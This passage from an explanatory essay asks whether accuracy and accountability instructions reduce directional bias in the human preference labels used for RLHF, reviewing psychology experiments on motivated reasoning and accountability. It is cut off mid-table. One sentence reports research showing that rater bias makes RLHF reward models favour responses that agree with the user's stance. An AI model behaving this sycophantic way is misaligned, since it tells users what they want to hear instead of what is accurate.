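# Do accuracy and accountability instructions reduce directional bias in human preference labels?

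## What are preference labels, and what counts as directional bias in them?

A preference label is a record of which of two or more AI responses to a prompt a person judged best. Companies that build language models buy these labels from paid raters and use them to train a second model, called the reward model, which gives any response a score. They use those scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It relies on human judgments because most people can tell which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer.

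The procedure accepts the rater's judgement without checking it. A rater who wants one answer to be true may judge it better for that reason, and the resulting label looks the same as an impartial one. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of psychological research on this kind of bias, includes experiments in which people judged with less bias after being told that they would have to defend their judgement or that it was important. The company or researcher who commissions ratings, called the requester, writes the guidelines and decides on pay. A requester could easily add either message to the guidelines, but the experiments don't show whether this would reduce bias in preference labels, because the participants were not rating AI responses.

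### From a prompt to a trained system

Suppose a user asks whether nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity than coal does, and a language model writes two responses. Response A correctly answers that coal kills far more, mostly through air pollution. Response B answers that nuclear power is deadlier and dwells on Chernobyl. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (revised up to September 2026) that the responses normally come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because labels on a very different model's writing are less useful.

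A rater reads the prompt and both responses, then chooses one. Many interfaces offer a graded scale instead. A five-point scale might run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while an eight-point scale doesn't allow ties. Lambert notes that Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work but still reduced each answer to A or B before training. The company requesting labels usually reaches raters through a data vendor, and the two firms agree on long written instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. A fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Requesters expect to discard more data from the early batches than from later ones.

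The training code receives the prompt, the two responses and one bit recording which response the rater chose, usually without the rater's reasons. The chosen response is not necessarily correct, since it may only be less wrong than the other.

The reward model learns from many such records. Most developers link its scores to raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two responses and d for the difference r(A) − r(B). The chance that a rater prefers A is then the logistic function of d:

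P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0, the difference d is 1.1 and the formula gives a 75% chance that a rater picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. The probability depends only on d, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. The difference d is also the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the odds (three to one in the first example).

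Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. It adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. If three in four raters choose A, the difference d settles near 1.1. At that point, a vote for B moves d three times as strongly as a vote for A, because the model considers it less likely. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the formula is a local approximation to a complicated process, not a claim that human values really lie on a single scale.

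In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the labelled pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. A lean in the labels enters training either way. For example, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows formally that when raters favour responses that agree with the user's stance, the learned reward is also higher for agreement.

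### How much of this people still do

Human raters once supplied nearly all of this feedback, but developers now use other sources too. In AI feedback, a language model compares the responses. Lambert explains in *Lecture 7* that this became practical only with models of about GPT-4's ability, and then spread because it was cheaper and much faster than hiring people. For mathematics and programming, developers often don't need preferences, because software can check the final answer or run the program against tests, and the result serves as the reward. For prompts without a checkable answer, a model can also grade each response against a rubric, which is a list of scoring criteria. When experts write the rubric, human judgement enters through the criteria instead of through comparisons between pairs of responses.

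Lambert writes in his textbook that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, but that AI feedback has not completely replaced human data. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets are Nvidia's HelpSteer collections. Anyone reasoning about raters' labels at the leading companies is therefore extrapolating from older papers and public sets like these.

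Automatic checks have probably taken over the questions on which raters are least likely to care which answer wins, such as whether a piece of code runs. Human comparison is probably most useful for judging tone, advice, fairness and disputed facts, where raters are more likely to want a particular answer to win. As human labels become a smaller share of the total, they could therefore become more prone to directional bias.

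Little is known about the raters except that most are professionals. Lambert reports that "professional workforces" now produce the data for the most popular models, and that requesters must book raters for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, name Scale AI, Appen and Outlier among the companies that provide the data. Users of chat products add some comparisons when an application shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. Lambert lists as an open question who the paid raters are and how their workplace affects their judgements.

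### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Kunda's review divides the motives that can affect a judgement into accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda argues that both work by affecting which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses. People with an accuracy goal use the ones that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the ones most likely to give the conclusion they want.

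That second process has limits, because people look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer and draw the conclusion they want only if they can find one. The bias is in how they search for that justification. For example, people who want to expect success at university may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and then feel that the evidence has led them to their forecast.

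A rater who opposes nuclear power could treat the two responses about coal in the same way. The rater thinks at once of Chernobyl but not of the deaths from coal smoke, reads Response A's figures more suspiciously than Response B's, and sincerely reports that B is better. A rater who knew that A was better but marked B to influence the system would instead be lying, and a reminder to be accurate would presumably do little about it.

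Directional goals can be financial as well as political. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, include material gain among the possible motives, so a rater who fears losing pay over rejected work may want to conclude that the response the requester seems to favour is better. They also treat accuracy goals and directional goals as separate quantities, so a person can care a great deal about being right and still badly want one answer to win. Other researchers place the two at opposite ends of a single scale, where more of one means less of the other. Hutmacher and colleagues find this less convincing because people hold several goals at once, even contradictory ones. If they are right, strengthening a rater's accuracy goal leaves the directional goal unchanged, and the outcome depends on how the two compete.

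### Random error, shortcuts and directional bias

A rater can vote for the false Response B without wanting it to win. The simplest cause is random error, as when a tired rater clicks B without reading. Liu and colleagues model raters as paying attention on some share of items, where they choose as the population of raters would, and choosing at random with equal odds on the rest. If attentive raters choose A 75% of the time and a fifth of all choices are random, A's share falls to 70%. Random choices move every comparison towards 50% but never past it, so A stays ahead on average, and buying more labels corrects most of the error. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. Some of that noise may well be honest disagreement, since, as they also stress, preferences usually have no true label to check against.

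Shortcuts cause a different kind of harm. If Response B is longer and more neatly formatted, a rater in a hurry may take its length as a sign of quality. Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that raters may also reward a confident tone, even when the answer is wrong. Collecting more labels does not fix this, because the next rater is likely to take the same shortcut. Still, the rater has no stake in the answer, and the same shortcut would have favoured Response A if A had been longer.

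Directional bias is a systematic lean in judgement towards a conclusion the judge favours. The rater who opposes nuclear power leans towards B because of what B concludes, and would still do so if B were half as long. The size of this lean, called tilt, is the amount it adds to the log-odds that a rater picks the favoured response. The earlier score difference was 1.1 in favour of A. A tilt of 1.5 towards B changes it to −0.4, which lowers the share of raters who choose A from 75% to 40% and gives the false answer the majority. A strong enough preference for longer responses could produce the same figures, so we cannot tell from a single set of votes which fault caused them.

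Changing the material or the raters can help separate directional bias from a preference for length. Swapping the lengths of the two responses should reverse a preference for length but leave directional bias unchanged. Raters who favour nuclear power should share the preference for length but lean the other way on the conclusion. This second comparison isn't decisive, because an opponent of nuclear power may have read for years that it is deadly, and may find B more plausible for that reason alone, without wanting it to be right. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s raised this objection against the whole literature on motivated reasoning, arguing that prior beliefs could explain every result that psychologists had attributed to motives. Hutmacher and colleagues still list how to distinguish the effects of beliefs and motives among the field's open questions.

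A preference label can be directionally biased only relative to a standard that does not depend on what the rater wants. If a requester asks which of two poems a rater likes more, a rater who picks the one whose politics they share has answered the question, and it is hard to see what the answer could be biased against. Guidelines provide a standard when they require raters to judge which response is more accurate or gives a fairer account of a dispute. For the coal question, the facts provide the standard. Many prompts fall between the coal question and the poems, and observers will disagree about whether a rater's choice on them reflects bias or a legitimate preference.

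### The two instructions

An accountability instruction tells judges that they will have to justify their judgement or that someone will review it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) used a typical laboratory version in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. Their participants gave opinions on four disputed policies, including capital punishment. Some were told only that their answers were confidential and untraceable. Others were also told that they would be asked to "explain and justify" their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. A requester might write, "A reviewer will go through a sample of your choices with you and ask you to explain each one."

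An importance instruction tells judges that their judgement matters or has serious consequences. In experiments Kunda describes, researchers told participants that the task reflected an important ability, that it was important to the experimenter, or that their evaluation would affect the life of the person they were evaluating. A rater could be told, "Your choices will train a system that people consult about their health, and a wrong choice may harm someone." The instruction doesn't have to mention a reviewer.

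Both messages are meant to create an accuracy goal, which according to Kunda requires making a wrong judgement matter more without making any particular conclusion more attractive. This is easy to get wrong in practice. For example, "A reviewer will check that you have chosen the safer response" makes raters accountable but also steers them towards a particular answer. Even with a neutrally worded message, a requester may mistake a general improvement in the labels for a reduction in directional bias. The labels may improve simply because raters read both responses to the end. That would reduce random error, and perhaps the preference for length, but the opponent of nuclear power could still choose B.

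## What did the original experiments find, and under what conditions?

In most of the experiments Kunda reviewed, people with an accuracy goal judged more carefully, and several well-known errors became smaller. Most of those errors came from shortcuts, such as giving too much weight to the information that came first, and the participants had no reason to want any particular answer. The improvement depended on when people learned they would have to justify their judgements, and to whom. Some errors persisted, probably because people didn't know a better way to judge.

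### Errors that became smaller

Kunda's explanation is that careful judgement takes time and effort, so people often settle for the first answer that seems good enough. They should be willing to work harder when a mistake would have worse consequences. In 1979, McAllister, Mitchell and Beach tested this by telling participants that a task was highly important, or by leading them to expect to defend their judgements to their peers. These participants chose more complex and time-consuming ways of reaching a decision. But the researchers had given them a list of strategies with the chance that each would be accurate, and Kunda points out that people might not make the same choice without such a list.

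In experiments published in 1983, and in 1985 with Shpitzajzen, Kruglanski and Freund let participants find their own strategies. Some participants expected to justify their judgements or to be evaluated. Others believed their verdict would affect the life of the person they were judging, a form of importance instruction. Participants with an accuracy goal relied less on their first impressions of a person, and less on ethnic stereotypes when they graded essays. They also showed less anchoring, the tendency to start from an arbitrary number and stay too close to it, when they estimated probabilities. Time pressure made the same errors worse, which fits the idea that haste causes them. Kunda reports the direction of these results but not their size.

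In 1983, Tetlock had 72 participants act as jurors in a written murder case. Jurors who did not expect to justify their verdicts gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. This effect did not appear among jurors who expected to justify their verdicts, and they also remembered the evidence better, according to the summary in Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989).

*Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) used a task with right answers, so it could test whether accountability made judgements more accurate. A paper trial can show only that judgements changed, because it has no true verdict. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire, then described each person and predicted that person's other answers. Those who expected to justify their views wrote more complex descriptions,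 predicted more accurately and were less overconfident. Kunda attributes part of the gain to the more complex thinking. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that an accountability instruction improves judgements.

The evidence for importance instructions is thinner. In 1977, Kassin and Hochreich told participants that a task reflected an important ability or mattered to the experimenter, and these participants were less quick to attribute a person's behaviour to character. But Tetlock and colleagues warn that importance and accountability instructions are not interchangeable, because raising a task's importance has increased overconfidence while accountability has reduced it. Kunda discusses a 1974 study by Sieber in which students who believed that an exam was their real midterm were similarly more overconfident than students who expected another exam if they did badly.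 Kunda suggests that the students with a second chance may have cared more about accuracy, in which case the study would agree with Tetlock and Kim's.

### Careful thinking or mere caution?

Some of these results might not involve any extra thought. People who have to justify a judgement may choose an answer near the middle of the scale because it is easier to defend. If people usually err by judging too extremely, that answer will look less biased.

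Tetlock tested this explanation in 1985 with the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining behaviour by character when circumstances explain it better. Suppose a student writes an essay in favour of a policy because a teacher assigned that side. The essay is weak evidence of the student's own opinion, yet readers tend to conclude that the student supports the policy. That conclusion would be reasonable if the student had chosen the side freely. A cautious reader would become less confident about the student's opinion in both cases, while a careful reader would do so only when the teacher chose the side. Accountable participants behaved like careful readers, drawing weaker conclusions than other participants when the writer had little choice but not when the writer had a lot.

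In both the trial and the attribution experiment, Tetlock showed some participants the evidence first and then, before they gave a judgement, told them they would be accountable. This late notice had no effect, which suggests that accountable people weren't only adjusting their answers to look good. If they had been, late notice should have worked just as well, because they had not yet answered.

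Kunda concludes that an accuracy goal changes how people take in the evidence. A juror who decides after two pages that the suspect is guilty may skim the rest. If the juror learns only afterwards that someone will ask for reasons, they cannot recall details they never took in.

### When trying harder does not help

Kunda also lists studies in which biases remained even when researchers paid or urged people to be accurate. One is hindsight bias, where people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Another is the availability heuristic, where people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People also continued to neglect the law of large numbers in some situations, treating a small sample as if it were as reliable as a large one.

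Kunda concludes from these failures that an accuracy goal can reduce a bias only if people have a better strategy, regard it as better than the one they would otherwise use, and can apply it at will. People who have never learned that small samples are unreliable, for example, have no better strategy to switch to. Someone trying to overcome hindsight bias may know that they should ignore the outcome but be unable to reason as if they didn't know it.

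*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested how much motivation alone reduces errors. In the experiment, 1,236 students in Nairobi worked on problems with known answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Other problems tested anchoring, logical reasoning, and whether students considered how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test. Each student worked on one kind of problem without a bonus, then on another kind with a bonus for a correct answer. Some students were offered about $1.30, a normal laboratory payment, and others about $130, more than the median student earned in a month.

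Students with the large bonus spent about 40% longer on the problems, but in five of the six tasks, error rates under the two bonuses were statistically indistinguishable. The exception was the bat-and-ball type of problem, where scores rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. With a month's income at stake, students still made errors 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the task. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and students who knew experimental economics to predict the results, and on average they expected the large bonus to improve performance by a further 25%.

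Kunda's conditions explain the pattern well. A student who thinks the ball costs 10 shillings can discover the mistake by adding up the prices, so a second look helps. Looking longer does little for a student who doesn't know how to combine a test result with the rarity of a disease. Enke and colleagues offer much the same interpretation.

The Nairobi result on anchoring is harder to reconcile with Kruglanski and Freund, whose participants anchored less when they wanted to be accurate. The difference may be in the motive, because the students in Nairobi earned money for being right but did not have to explain their answers to anyone. The experiment therefore does not show that an accountability instruction would have failed too, but it makes it hard to believe that caring more about accuracy is enough by itself.

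### When extra thought makes judgement worse

Kunda also warns that accuracy goals can do harm, since people who reflect longer may use a bad method they believe is good. Kunda's example is Tetlock and Boettger's experiment on the dilution effect, the tendency of irrelevant details to weaken the conclusions people draw from relevant ones.

In the experiment, 160 undergraduates predicted the grade average of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned extra facts, such as that he was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month. At least 80% of a separate group had rated each of these extra facts as worthless for predicting grades. Participants were told to predict the university's average, about 3.0, if the information seemed useless.

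Students who were promised confidentiality predicted a grade 0.58 points from the average when they knew only the study hours. Adding irrelevant facts reduced this distance to 0.32. Among students who expected a taped interview about their impressions, the irrelevant facts reduced it from 0.62 to 0.11, which removed most of the effect of study hours on their predictions.

Caution cannot explain this, because accountable students were just as willing as the others to make an extreme prediction from the study hours alone. When Tetlock and Boettger added relevant facts, such as that a hard-working Robert also found his courses interesting, accountable students made more extreme predictions than the others. They seem to have used whatever information they had. One took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial and would get poor grades. Another thought that because Robert occasionally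 played sport, he had a lot of energy and would do well. Tetlock and Boettger conclude that accountability made people use more information without making them better at telling which of it was useful.

The same pattern appeared when the students judged whether a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser. This is weaker confirmation than a separate experiment would provide, because the same 160 students answered both questions, with only ten in each condition.

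### Conformity and bolstering

People who have to justify a judgement sometimes think harder about it. At other times they may adopt a view that the audience will like, or they may put their effort into defending a position they have already taken instead of examining it, which is called bolstering. Tetlock and colleagues predicted when each would happen and tested the predictions in their 1989 experiment on disputed policies.

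The experiment had 325 participants. Some expected to explain their opinions to a person they knew nothing about, while others learned that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. A control group expected no conversation. The researchers also varied whether participants wrote down their thoughts before or after marking their opinions on a scale.

Coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A participant who saw only one side of an issue scored 1. One who weighed the horror of some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3, and higher scores required connecting such considerations with each other. The average scores were:

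| Whom participants expected to face | Thoughts written before the opinion | Thoughts written after the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability clearly produced more complex thought only when participants did not know the other person's views and had not yet committed themselves. They apparently tried to anticipate objections from any direction. Their average complexity score, 2.05, was still well below the score for plainly recognising two sides.

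Participants who knew the other person's views tended to move towards them. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, participants who wrote their thoughts first averaged 4.80 if they expected no conversation, 5.48 if they expected to talk to a liberal and 4.36 if they expected to talk to a conservative. This conformity disappeared among participants who marked their opinions straight away, although Tetlock and colleagues had thought of conformity as a way of avoiding effort. They suggest that people imagined how the other person saw the issue and then absorbed part of that view. People who conform in this way may be sincere, and may not notice that they are doing it.

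Professionals, like students, can conform. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, ran a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could instead lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to.

Bolstering appeared among participants who had marked their opinions first. Their later thoughts were simpler if they expected to justify those opinions than if they did not, and participants generally listed more thoughts on the side that most of them already favoured. All of them had known about the conversation before marking an opinion, so preventing bolstering required both early notice and a chance to think before committing. A requester who asks raters to click on a response and then write a justification uses the order that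 led to bolstering. The bolstering could not have changed the participants' opinions, which they had already recorded, but it could make people less willing to correct a mistake later.

### The audience and what it asks about

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed such findings in 1999 and concluded that accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thought when people learn of it before they form an opinion, do not know the audience's views, and answer to an audience that is reasonably well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgement. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, which summarises the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of this work, lists only early notice, unknown views, and an audience that people believe to be well informed and interested in accuracy.

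Most of these conditions discourage people from taking shortcuts. People cannot conform to views they do not know, and a superficial argument is unlikely to satisfy someone who understands the subject. But the conditions come from separate experiments, so a requester cannot tell from the list how much of the benefit would remain if one were missing.

The condition about how people reached their judgement concerns process accountability. Under outcome accountability, people answer for whether the judgement turned out well. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) report that most earlier research found process accountability better for accuracy. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which process accountability made people less likely to keep investing in a failing project and better at judging how confident they should be. One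 explanation is that outcome accountability is more stressful, because people may be punished for bad luck, whereas those who answer for their method know they will be safe if it was sensible. Another is that people who answer for outcomes know they need to be right but aren't told how.

The advantage does not extend to every task. Patil and colleagues cite experiments by de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga in which outcome accountability lowered performance on simple analytical tasks but raised it on tasks that needed more holistic judgement. Choosing the better of two long answers may well be more like the holistic tasks, so asking raters to defend their method could be less useful than the other results suggest.

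Outcome accountability can also change which mistakes people make without making them better at the task. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, give the example of analysts who must decide whether a country is secretly building nuclear weapons. Some innocent countries look guilty and vice versa, so pressure cannot remove every error. An analyst who fears blame for missing a weapons programme will raise more false alarms, and one who fears blame for false alarms will miss more programmes.

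Patil and colleagues think the laboratory evidence may overstate the benefits of process accountability. In most of the experiments, participants did not know what their evaluators considered a good method, so they had to find one that anybody would accept. Organisations usually tell employees which method is approved, so employees can satisfy a reviewer by following it even when it is a poor one. Requesters' long written guidelines could have the same effect, since a rater who can cite the right paragraph may not need to think further.

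They also suspect that process accountability conveyed more respect than outcome accountability. Participants who answered for their process usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel valued, while those who answered for outcomes often received only a bonus for good results. Part of the apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore come from being treated with respect. Wording could matter for the same reason. People tend to react badly to controls that imply they are lazy or incompetent, so "you will be required to explain" could work less well than "we ask that you explain."

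### Later reviews and a replication

The research has grown considerably since Kunda's review. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a 2019 systematic review by Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, covers 266 experiments from 211 articles. They searched databases for "accountability" together with "experiment" (Aleksovska, 2019, supplement), so the review is a much better guide to accountability instructions than to importance instructions.

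The most frequent effect of accountability in these experiments was longer decision times. This agrees with Kunda's claim about effort, but the students in Nairobi also took longer without becoming much more accurate. The experiments were also rather unlike paid work, since 83% took place in a laboratory and 73% used mostly students. Effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals, so accountability may have less influence on professional raters.

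Results for particular errors also vary. Accountability made Kruglanski and Freund's participants rely less on ethnic stereotypes, but Hall (2015) cites a 1989 study by Gordon, Rozelle and Baxter in which it increased age stereotyping. Research on performance appraisal is more encouraging, and closer to preference rating because people score someone else's work. Mero and Motowidlo (*Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, 1995) had 247 undergraduates rate performance in a videotaped simulation. Later researchers cite the experiment as evidence that accountability can make judgements more accurate.

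*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) adapted Tetlock's mock trial for professionals, replacing the murder suspect with the head of a bankrupt semi-public organisation who might be guilty of mismanagement. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence, nine on each side, without taking notes or going back. They then estimated the likelihood of guilt from 0 to 100 and justified the estimate from memory.

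The first two experiments, with 86 students and 77 professional regulators, confirmed that the order of the evidence sways people. Both groups gave too much weight to what they had read last, whereas Tetlock's jurors had given too much to what they read first. The researchers attributed this to procedure, because Tetlock's jurors had two minutes to think before recalling the evidence. Accountability made no difference in either group. The researchers had placed the notice that someone would assess the judgements among other information, and they learned in discussions afterwards that some participants had missed or disregarded it.

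In a third experiment, with 85 judges and other legal professionals, the researchers used a stronger message, telling accountable participants that they would have to explain their judgement face to face to their peers and professors at the same workshop. These participants recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer factual mistakes than the others. They were no more likely to weigh the two sides against each other in their written justifications, although accountability is supposed to encourage this. The paper's abstract also reports that accountability removed the effect of order, but the detailed results concern recall, mistakes and reasoning style. The experiment therefore supports Tetlock's finding about memory more firmly than the finding about bias.

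## Does a wish to be accurate help when the judge also wants a particular answer?

A rater who opposes nuclear power wants a particular answer, unlike the jurors and essay graders in the early experiments. By 1990, nobody had seriously studied what happens when such a wish conflicts with the goal of being accurate. Kunda suspected that a stronger wish to be accurate would often make the bias worse.

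Later experiments give this suspicion little direct support. On short factual questions about politics, a reminder to be accurate or a small payment usually removed between about 30% and two-thirds of the partisan lean. But when people judged longer arguments on subjects they cared about, they still leaned strongly even though researchers had asked them to be fair. Much seems to depend on whether people believe the answer they want or only say they do.

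### Why trying harder could increase bias

Justifying a welcome conclusion takes effort, and Kunda reasoned that people may put in more of that effort when being wrong would have serious consequences for them. If a requester says that a reviewer will ask for reasons, the opponent of nuclear power might look harder for faults in Response A and vote for B with greater confidence.

In outcome-dependency experiments, people judge someone on whom their own prospects depend. In a 1976 study by Berscheid, Graziano, Monson and Dermer, participants watched a taped discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to their future date and remembered more about that person. They also liked their date more than the other two people and rated their date's personality more positively and more confidently. Kunda's explanation is that participants wanted both to know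 what their date was like and to find that the date was nice. The first goal made them watch closely, and the second made them judge the date favorably.

In a 1987 study by Neuberg and Fiske, all participants expected to meet a partner, but only some expected their reward to depend on how well the partner performed. When the partner's self-description contained no surprises, participants whose reward depended on the partner spent longer on it and liked the partner more than the others did. Neuberg and Fiske took the extra attention as a sign of more accurate judgement. Kunda doubts this because these participants' liking for the partner did not depend on how much they had learned about the partner as an individual.

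A 1989 experiment by Klein and Kunda shows more clearly that wanting a particular answer caused the bias. Participants saw a man get a perfect score in a history quiz and expected to play either with him or against him. Future partners rated his ability higher than future opponents did. The opponents thought that luck played a larger part in the game and that the average student was better at it, which made his score less impressive. They still rated him above average, so the facts limited their bias.

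Directional bias also seems to depend on how much material the judge has to support the answer they want. In 1988, Omoto and Borgida found that White men who expected to date a White woman paid more attention to the information about her but did not rate her as more likeable. That information covered little more than her tastes in things like food and colours, and Kunda suggests that it was too thin to support a flattering impression. A long AI response on a disputed subject contains far more that a rater could use to justify a preferred judgement.

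These experiments show that close attention and bias can occur together. They don't show that the attention increased the bias, because none of them strengthened the accuracy goal while leaving the directional goal unchanged. Kunda also reports that extra attention did not account for the extra liking in the dating experiment, which fits poorly with the idea that more thought produces more bias.

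Kunda cites Pyszczynski and Greenberg as examples of the more common view, that a strong accuracy goal minimises the influence of a directional one. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, a similar view was still common in 2025. The disagreement is about how people use the extra effort that an accuracy goal prompts. A person who fears being wrong might check the answer they want as carefully as the one they don't, or might only look for better reasons to accept the answer they want.

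An instruction could make preference labels much more or much less accurate, depending on how raters respond to it. In the coal example, 40% of raters chose correctly when the tilt towards the false response was 1.5. If an instruction halved the tilt, 59% would choose correctly. If it led raters to build better justifications for the answer they wanted and raised the tilt to 2, 29% would choose correctly.

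### Asking people to be fair

In the best-known experiment on biased evaluation of evidence, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Both sides found more faults in the study they disliked, such as a small sample or missing controls, and said afterwards that their views had become stronger. Some of these faults came from lists of criticisms and replies that the researchers had given them. Before seeing a list, participants who had read one study moved towards its conclusion, whatever their original view. This fits Kunda's claim that people accept an unwelcome conclusion if they can't find a way to reject it.

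The follow-up, *Considering the opposite a corrective strategy for social judgement* (Lord, Preston and Lepper, 1984), tested two remedies in two experiments with 150 participants. According to Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017), some participants in the death penalty experiment read instructions to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to weigh the evidence like a judge or juror. Others learned to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction.

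In the death penalty experiment, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to be fair did. Kunda lists the experiment among those in which urging people to be accurate failed to eliminate bias. Participants who read the appeal may well have tried to be fair, but they probably thought they already were. A person who finds a real flaw in an unwelcome study has no reason to feel biased, and can discover the double standard only by asking whether the same flaw would have mattered in a welcome one. The death penalty experiment is a better guide to directional bias than the other experiment, which concerned impressions of someone's personality and gave participants no obvious stake in the answer.

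A requester could adapt the method by writing, "Before you choose, ask whether you would accept this evidence if it supported the opposite conclusion." On the coal question, an opponent of nuclear power might realise that they would have trusted the same kind of mortality estimates if the estimates had made nuclear power look worse. This instruction fits less well when a response contains little evidence. Reversing a true one-line answer makes it false, so a rater should judge it differently.

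Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments that come closer to a rater's work, because participants judged the quality of written arguments. Political science students, 126 in one experiment and 136 in the other, rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The arguments came from political organisations, and other students had found the two sets about equally strong. The researchers repeatedly told participants to set their feelings aside, and told them that they would later have to explain the controversy to other students.

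Participants nevertheless rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. With attitudes and the balance of ratings both scaled from 0 to 1, moving from complete opposition to complete support for affirmative action shifted the balance by 0.42 in the first experiment. The shift was 0.67 among the third of participants who knew most about politics, while the least knowledgeable third showed no reliable effect. These groups had only 24 and 17 people, but the most knowledgeable participants showed a clear bias on both issues in both experiments.

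Knowledgeable participants and those with strong attitudes took 25% to 50% longer over arguments they disagreed with, so the bias did not come from laziness. In the second experiment, participants also wrote down their thoughts about some of the arguments, and most of their thoughts about the ones they disagreed with were attacks. When participants could choose which arguments to read, the most knowledgeable made 70% to 75% of their selections from organisations on their own side.

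Kunda's conjecture predicts this pattern, but the results do not confirm the conjecture. Every participant was asked to be even-handed, so we cannot tell whether the bias would have been larger or smaller without that request. The experiments do show that a great deal of bias can remain when people are asked to be fair and expect to explain their judgments to others. They also suggest that longer reading times are not proof that an instruction has worked, since a rater may be spending the extra time looking for reasons to reject the better response.

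### Expecting to justify an opinion

Bolsen, Druckman and Cook found a more encouraging result in a 2014 survey experiment about an American energy law. They told some respondents which party supported the law, and people tended to follow their own party. This effect largely disappeared when the researchers also asked respondents to be even-handed and told them they would have to justify their opinions.

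The instructions resembled those of Taber and Lodge, so the difference in results probably comes from what people were judging. Gun control and affirmative action arouse strong feelings, whereas few people have a settled opinion about a particular energy law. A respondent who supports the law because their party does may be using the party's position as a shortcut, which they will drop when they expect to have to give reasons. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that how closely a subject touches a person's identity may best predict the strength of motivated reasoning, but they call for more research.

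The energy experiment comes closest to testing an accountability instruction against a preferred conclusion. It can't show that people's opinions became more correct, because there is no correct level of support for a law. It also asked people to be even-handed while leading them to expect to justify their answers, so a requester can't tell which of the two caused the effect. For raters, it suggests that an accountability instruction may help when a response merely carries the label of a favoured party or cause, but help less when the rater has argued about the subject for years.

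### Appeals and payments on factual questions

Political surveys offer a cleaner test because they can include questions with known answers. Supporters of the American president's party usually describe the economy as healthier than opponents do, even when asked about the unemployment rate. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether people give less partisan answers when accuracy matters more to them. They asked two nationally representative samples, 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, about topics such as unemployment and the federal debt. George W. Bush, a Republican, was president both times.

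In 2004, the researchers offered some respondents $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, they offered one group $2 and gave another group only an on-screen message. In the message, they explained why they were asking, said that the questions had right and wrong answers, and added in red that "it is really important that you answer these questions as accurately as you can". Both groups also learned that they would see their scores at the end.

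The researchers called an error favourable if it flattered the respondent's own party, and measured bias as the share of favourable errors minus the share of unfavourable ones. The 2008 results, for questions that did not mention the president, were:

| Share of answers | No message or payment | Appeal for accuracy | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable errors | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
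| Correct answers | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Unfavourable errors | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Bias, in percentage points | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

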